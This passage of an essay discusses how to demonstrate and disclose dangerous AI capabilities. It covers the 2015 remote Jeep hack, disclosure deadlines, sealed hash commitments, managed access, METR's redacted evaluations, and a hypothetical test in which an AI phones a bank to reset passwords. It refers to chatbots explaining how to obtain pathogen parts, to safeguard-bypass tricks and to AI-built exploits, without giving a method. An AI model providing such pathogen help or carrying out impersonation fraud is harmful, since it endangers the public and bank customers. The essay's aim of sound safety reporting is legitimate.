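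Synthetic DNA is not infectious without skilled laboratory work, and the blogger Chemjobber mocked the props, writing that Casagrande "may as well have brought a raw steak". This criticism underrates the demonstration if the chatbot did choose a dangerous pathogen and explain how to obtain the parts, because an attacker would need both. A chemist can't tell whether it did without seeing the conversation, which the presenters had good reason to keep private. Someone trusted by both sides could have read the conversation and published their assessment without revealing the instructions.

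## How to design a demonstration and how much of it to publish

The details an outsider needs to check a claim about a dangerous AI system are often the ones an attacker would want. If CivAI published its chatbot's instructions for making anthrax, microbiologists could judge them, but anyone could try to follow them. As long as the instructions stay private, outsiders can't tell whether CivAI tested them carefully.

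Many useful details are fairly harmless, which narrows the conflict. Lewis and colleagues compare a harmful project to a puzzle. The pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous to publish, because they save an attacker the most work. A model's failure rate, the cost of the test and the amount of human help are rarely among those pieces. A demonstrator can usually publish all three and withhold the step where an amateur would get stuck.

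### The Jeep on the highway

A demonstrator can sometimes prove a danger without revealing the method. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while the Wired reporter Andy Greenberg was driving it on a highway in St. Louis. From a house about ten miles away, they turned up the radio, ran the wipers and then cut the transmission, so that the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Wired published the story on 21 July. Three days later, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

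Anyone could understand what had happened to the Jeep without reading any code. Fiat Chrysler could also fix the flaw with a software update, which was ready when the story appeared because Miller and Valasek had told the company about the flaw about nine months earlier. They later published much of their research but left out a part of the attack that had taken them months to work out.

Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek had tried a weaker demonstration in 2013, when they sat inside a Ford and a Toyota with laptops wired to the cars' electronics. The carmakers replied that an attacker would have to be in the car. Their remote attack in 2015 removed that objection. Similarly, the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues tested the belief that amateurs lack the practical skills for lab work. Demonstrators can learn a lot by asking sceptics beforehand what result would change their minds.

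A quieter approach had worked slowly at General Motors. In 2010, university researchers privately told the company that they could take over one of its cars remotely, but they didn't name the model in public. General Motors took almost five years to fix the problem completely. Secrecy was probably only part of the reason. It kept customers from demanding a repair, but the company also had no easy way to update its cars at the time.

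The Jeep demonstration was seriously flawed because it involved other drivers on the highway who had not agreed to take part. Miller and Valasek could have used a test track.

Demonstrations of AI misuse often lack the visible proof and the recall that the Jeep case had. Nobody can safely show an audience that a recipe for a virus works, so the presenter shows only the recipe, which most viewers can't judge. If the model's weights are public, no company can recall the model. A trick for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards is a better subject, because the company can repair the safeguards and the presenter can then show the same trick failing. That would also give the audience efficacy information, which many frightening demonstrations leave out.

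### Deadlines for repairs

Miller and Valasek followed a version of coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, usually with a deadline, and publishes when the deadline passes or a repair is available. Reporting privately first protects users, the deadline gives the software's makers a reason to hurry, and publication lets outsiders check the finding.

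For years the usual disclosure deadline was 90 days. On 16 November 2026, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut it to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for security flaws, will shorten its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026).

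Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadline for serious bugs because AI makes it more likely that someone else will find the same flaw, according to Zorz (2026), *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance each month of finding a flaw on their own. The risk over 90 days is then about 3%, which is tolerable if the repair is difficult. If better AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the risk is 49% over 90 days, compared with 20% over 30 days. Keeping a flaw secret for longer mostly protects users when attackers are unlikely to find it themselves.

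Anthropic's new *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* can give maintainers who are making progress another 14 days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is 7 days. Anthropic also generally accepts the maintainer's view of how severe a flaw is, which matters because Claude's ratings have tended to be high.

Anthropic normally waits 30 days after a repair comes out before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. This wait protects users less than it used to. Attackers can compare the old and new code to see what changed, and Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview built working attacks from little more than a flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the repair. Skilled researchers used to need days or weeks to build each attack.

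A deadline works only if people expect the finder to keep to it. In June, VulnCheck counted ten of Anthropic's findings that were still unpublished after the 90-day limit, and another 168 were due to reach it within a month. The November announcement gave maintainers 30 more days to fix overdue serious flaws and set 1 January as the date to start publishing any that remained unfixed, according to 凤凰网's *AI找漏洞太快* (2026), a Chinese report.

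In January, Anthropic must decide whether to publish the flaws it found or keep granting maintainers extensions. Maintainers had repaired only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported by early November, and many maintainers are volunteers who can't work faster just because a company sets a deadline. Publishing would expose the users of unrepaired software. With more extensions, maintainers would learn that they can ignore the deadline, and outsiders would still be unable to check the findings.

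Disclosure deadlines make sense for flaws that someone can fix, but they make little sense for a method of making a pathogen more dangerous, because no one can patch the human immune system the way a developer patches software.

### Sealed evidence

A demonstrator who can't yet publish a finding can publish a hash of it now to prove later that they had it, as Anthropic did with some of its Mythos reports. This is called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can practically reconstruct a long document from a good hash.

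But the document must be hard to guess. If it contained only "yes" or "no", a reader could hash both words and see which matched. Adding a long random string to the document prevents this.

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each sealed document includes the location of the flaw, steps for reproducing it, and the severity ratings that Claude and any outside firm had given it before the document was sealed. If the firm later changes its rating, readers can see both versions. This prevents Anthropic from quietly replacing an embarrassing rating with a better one.

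Carlini and colleagues admitted in a footnote that the sealed files "could be empty". The dates are also weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic says the "date committed" in its 7,349-entry ledger comes from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove that Anthropic had a finding in April, an outsider needs a copy of the hash that somebody saved in April.

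The public record has still been useful. Three of Anthropic's totals fell between October and November, partly because it found that many of the flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another. It marked the duplicates in the ledger and explained the lower figures.

Researchers could also use commitments to report AI demonstrations more honestly. Before starting, a team could seal a plan that specifies 20 runs and defines success. If the team later showed one alarming run, the audience could check the plan and ask about the other 19. The team would have to list every plan it sealed. Otherwise, it could seal ten and open only the one that worked.

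### Letting vetted people see the details

Some details may be too dangerous to publish for years. Managed access lets vetted people examine them in the meantime. The biosecurity board wanted this arrangement for the redacted influenza papers but could not set it up.

In October 2025, Science published a paper, led by researchers at Microsoft, on AI-designed proteins and the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. The general findings are public, but a separate nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), holds the sensitive data and code, which the researchers sorted into tiers by hazard. Anyone who wants access tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Its experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement also allows for releasing data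 once the danger has passed, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

This solves several of the problems that made the influenza scheme fail. An organisation had agreed to do the work before publication, and it could consider applicants from any country without a government classifying anything. A scientist who doubts the paper also doesn't need its authors' permission to check it.

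Anthropic ran the managed access programme for Mythos Preview itself and chose the roughly 50 participating organisations. Quartz (2026) reported that the early terms required partners to keep their findings inside the programme, until Anthropic changed the terms in May. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes lawmakers' concern that restricting disclosure could hinder wider defensive efforts.

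Such schemes tend to favour insiders. A large bank gets months to repair its systems while a small hospital doesn't know what to look for. Well-connected researchers publish first. The company's critics, who are the most likely to find a mistake, may never get access. Insiders who want to hold back competitors can also easily describe their motive as caution. Lewis and colleagues quote a commentary in which Paul Keim, who had chaired the board in the influenza case, called it "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

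Admitting more people also raises the risk of a leak. If each organisation has a 0.1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with 50 organisations and about 39% with 500. A risk of this size may be acceptable for a list of software flaws, which loses its value as people fix them, but not for a pathogen.

The unfairness is easier to reduce than the leaks. Someone other than the company can decide who gets access. Whoever decides can publish the criteria, the number of applicants refused and a date for reconsidering the restrictions, and can reserve places for known critics. Anthropic at least widened access in October, when it expanded a programme that lets vetted security professionals test its most powerful models with fewer safeguards, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026).

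### Outside testers and what they may publish

Most people will never apply for access, so they need someone to examine the evidence for them and publish a verdict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it gives evaluators deep access instead. In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access like that of its own employees.

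METR has published findings unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a section of the company's risk report and wrote that "we do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". One of its objections was that Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

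On the same day, METR published a larger study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company could restrict a report about chemical weapons in the same way, although this study was not about misuse.

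Readers knew about the gap because METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had used its power to redact, and whether any finding depended significantly on what was missing. METR also listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Without those terms, the published report might have looked complete. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on four AI companies, included a more reassuring notice that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where noted.

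A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full November report. Anthropic refused in a letter on 4 December, but said it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair wrote back the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December and saying the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

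Byrne's request is reasonable, since a committee can read a document without publishing it. Anthropic said it was worried about other developers, and a few MPs with an expert adviser would not use the document to build a rival model. The committee could at least tell the public whether METR's conclusions seemed to follow from the hidden evidence.

The redactions matter more because much of the evidence, METR wrote, had several plausible interpretations. If an outside tester watches an AI model take over a test network, almost any competent observer would report the same thing, so readers lose little by not seeing the logs. When experts have to weigh conflicting signs, they may reach different verdicts, as the influenza board did. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment. She doubts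 that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" makes sense yet, since companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify or falsify.

Outside testers also have interests, as METR acknowledged after the Hugging Face investigation. METR says on its website that five AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have given it access to models and free use of them. Companies can also offer less access than they promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

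An outside evaluation is therefore much more useful when the tester also publishes who paid for it, what the tester could see, what the company could remove from the report, and whether the conclusions depended on anything the company removed.

### What a sound report contains

A demonstrator can supply most of what an audience needs without giving away a dangerous method. A sound report includes:

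- What people can do without the AI. If researchers don't give another group the same task and ordinary tools, the audience will credit the AI with everything that happened.
- How many attempts succeeded and how many failed, because a single success doesn't reveal the rate. For a system that reports flaws, this includes false alarms, which Anthropic left out for most software when it announced Mythos.
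- All the help that people gave, including instructions, passwords and corrections. Otherwise readers may think the system had the idea itself, as many did with GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA.
- The cost of the whole project in time and money, because it determines who could afford to copy it. Carlini and colleagues did this well for their search of OpenBSD.
- What the researchers did not test. A model that defeats an undefended network may fail against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.
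- What the speaker sells, who paid for the work and who gains if people believe it. Readers will wonder anyway, and an omission looks worse if a journalist finds it first.
- What the audience can do, with evidence that it works. People who hear only about the threat may decide that nothing will help.

The researchers should also say whether each limitation probably makes the danger look greater or smaller than it is. "The bank's staff knew a test was coming, so real attacks may succeed more often" is more useful than "We tested only one bank," which leaves a reader unsure whether to worry more or less.

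### One announcement, before and after

Imagine a start-up called Lantern that sells fraud-detection software to banks. It tests an AI system that phones a call centre, pretends to be a customer and asks for a new password. Its press office drafts this announcement:

> Our AI talked its way into a bank customer's account in under four minutes. Nobody's savings are safe.

The first sentence might be perfectly true. A version that followed the list would read more like this:

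> AI callers are about as good as human fraudsters at getting a bank to reset a password, and they cost far less, but phoning the customer back stopped them in our tests. Our AI made 60 calls to a call centre that had agreed to the test and got a new password 9 times. Human callers with the same script succeeded in 7 of 60 calls, so the difference could easily be chance. Each AI call cost about $0.40 and each human call about $11, not counting the two weeks we spent on the script. We gave every caller the customer's name, address and date of birth, and we restarted the AI during five calls. In 30 extra AI calls, mixed in at random with the others, staff phoned the customer's registered number before changing anything, and none of those calls succeeded. Staff knew that tests might happen that month, so real attacks may succeed more often. We did not test criminals who had also taken over the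 customer's phone number, and phoning back might not stop them. We sell fraud-detection software, so we benefit if banks worry about this. Banks can start phoning customers back without buying anything from us, and customers can ask whether their bank does it.

The longer version makes the AI look less persuasive but in one respect more dangerous. At these prices, each successful AI fraud costs about $2.70 in calls, compared with about $94 for a human caller. A gang could therefore try many more customers, which readers could not have learned from the original announcement. The longer version also includes a cheap remedy, which the press office may have left out because it competes with Lantern's product.

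Even if the true success rate against a bank that phones back were 5%, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no successes in 30 calls. The bank should adopt the practice of phoning back but keep looking for fraud.

Lantern could make the claim easier to trust by sealing its test plan before the first call. Afterwards it could give all the recordings to a university team and let them publish their own count. It should give the bank time to change its procedure before naming the bank. The public doesn't need the wording that worked best on staff, which is the part a fraudster would most want.

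### Whether caveats blunt a warning

Lantern's press officer could fairly object that hardly anyone would share the longer version. A rival could also quote "the difference could easily be chance" and leave out the price. The short version would at least get the attention of bank managers who have ignored fraud for years. Howard thought something similar had happened with GPT-2, when he had been describing a danger for some time but people noticed it only after OpenAI dramatised it.

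It's good for readers to be somewhat less alarmed, since the short version claimed that nobody's savings were safe and the tests didn't show that. A more serious problem is that readers may see several caveats and conclude that the warning is baseless. Companies can deliberately encourage this conclusion. The cigarette executives of 1953 didn't need to deny that smoking was dangerous as long as they could keep asking for more research.

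Some evidence suggests that admitting a warning's limits need not ruin it. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment on icy roads, people followed advice more often and made better decisions when they also saw the probability of freezing. In the fear-appeal studies that allowed a comparison, moderately frightening messages worked about as well as highly frightening ones. None of these experiments tested a list of caveats about AI, so the press officer could still be right about Lantern.

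A demonstrator can reduce the problem by putting the most important limit in the headline and the others further down. Lantern's revised opening says that the AI is about as good as a human and cheaper, and that phoning back stopped it. A newspaper could print those two sentences alone without misleading readers much.

Gathering complete evidence can also take too long. Hong and colleagues needed 153 volunteers to estimate uplift in the laboratory, and the result was still uncertain. If Lantern found that criminals were already using its method, it should tell the banks that day rather than first spend three months hiring human callers for comparison. It should say that it doesn't yet know how much the AI adds and give a date for the rest of the results.
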